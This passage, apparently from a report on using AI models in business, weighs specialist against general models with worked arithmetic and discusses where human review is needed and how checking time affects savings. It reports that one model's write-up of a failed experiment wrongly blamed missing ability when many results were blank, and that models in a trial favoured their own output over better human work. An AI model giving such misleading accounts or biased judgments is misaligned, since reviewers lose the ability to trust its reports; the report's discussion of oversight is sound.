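Suppose a general model is right 80 percent of the time in every domain. Each specialist is right 88 percent of the time in its own domain and 60 percent of the time elsewhere. If r is the share of requests that reach the right specialist, then

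accuracy with specialists = 88r + 60(1 − r)

The specialists' average is higher than 80 percent only if r, the share of requests sent to the right specialist, is above about 0.71. They would average 86.6 percent and be clearly better if 95 percent of requests were sent correctly, but would average 78.2 percent and be slightly worse if only 65 percent were.

Ambiguous requests are the hardest to route to specialist models. "Can we end this contract early?" might be a question about the law or about what the company can afford. A system that sends it to a legal model has already picked the first reading, and that model may never address the second. A general model could at least identify both. This is much less of a problem for routine work with clear categories, such as assigning billing codes.

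Using specialist models also requires more testing, since each one can change separately. A fair comparison is between complete systems, including the software that routes requests. A cheaper option is to use different general models for different work, which needs no specialist training. Based on Epoch's scores, GPT-6 Astra for mathematics and Fable 5.1 for programming would have been a sensible choice.

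### Where people need to check the work

People most need to check work where a mistake could do serious harm before anyone notices, such as a drug dose or a court deadline. They also need to check how a model has interpreted an unclear request, preferably before the model does much of the work. A draft internal summary needs less checking if its readers know the subject and can easily correct it.

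A reviewer who reads only for flow will miss many mistakes, because models' failed reasoning traces are nearly as coherent as their successful ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra's report on its failed pilot experiment concluded that the models lacked some ability. A reader could easily accept this, because nothing in the explanation revealed that the token limit was too low. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to open the results and see that 22 percent of them were blank. Similarly, a reviewer in a law firm would have to open the cited judgment and confirm that it supports the argument.

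Asking a model to check the work is risky for a similar reason. In Epoch's November trial, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A second model may catch simple errors, but it could favor the same kinds of output as the first and miss the same errors. A firm should find out how often the second model agrees with an experienced employee before relying on it.

Checking takes time, which affects whether using a model is worthwhile at all:

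time saved = time to do the job by hand − time to check − (share of jobs that need fixing × time to fix one)

If a report takes two hours to write and half an hour to check, and 40 percent of the model's drafts need 90 minutes of repair, the model saves an average of 54 minutes per report. If 80 percent need 110 minutes of repair, it saves only 2 minutes. A firm under pressure to show savings might shorten the checks, which would hide the need for repairs and let errors reach clients.
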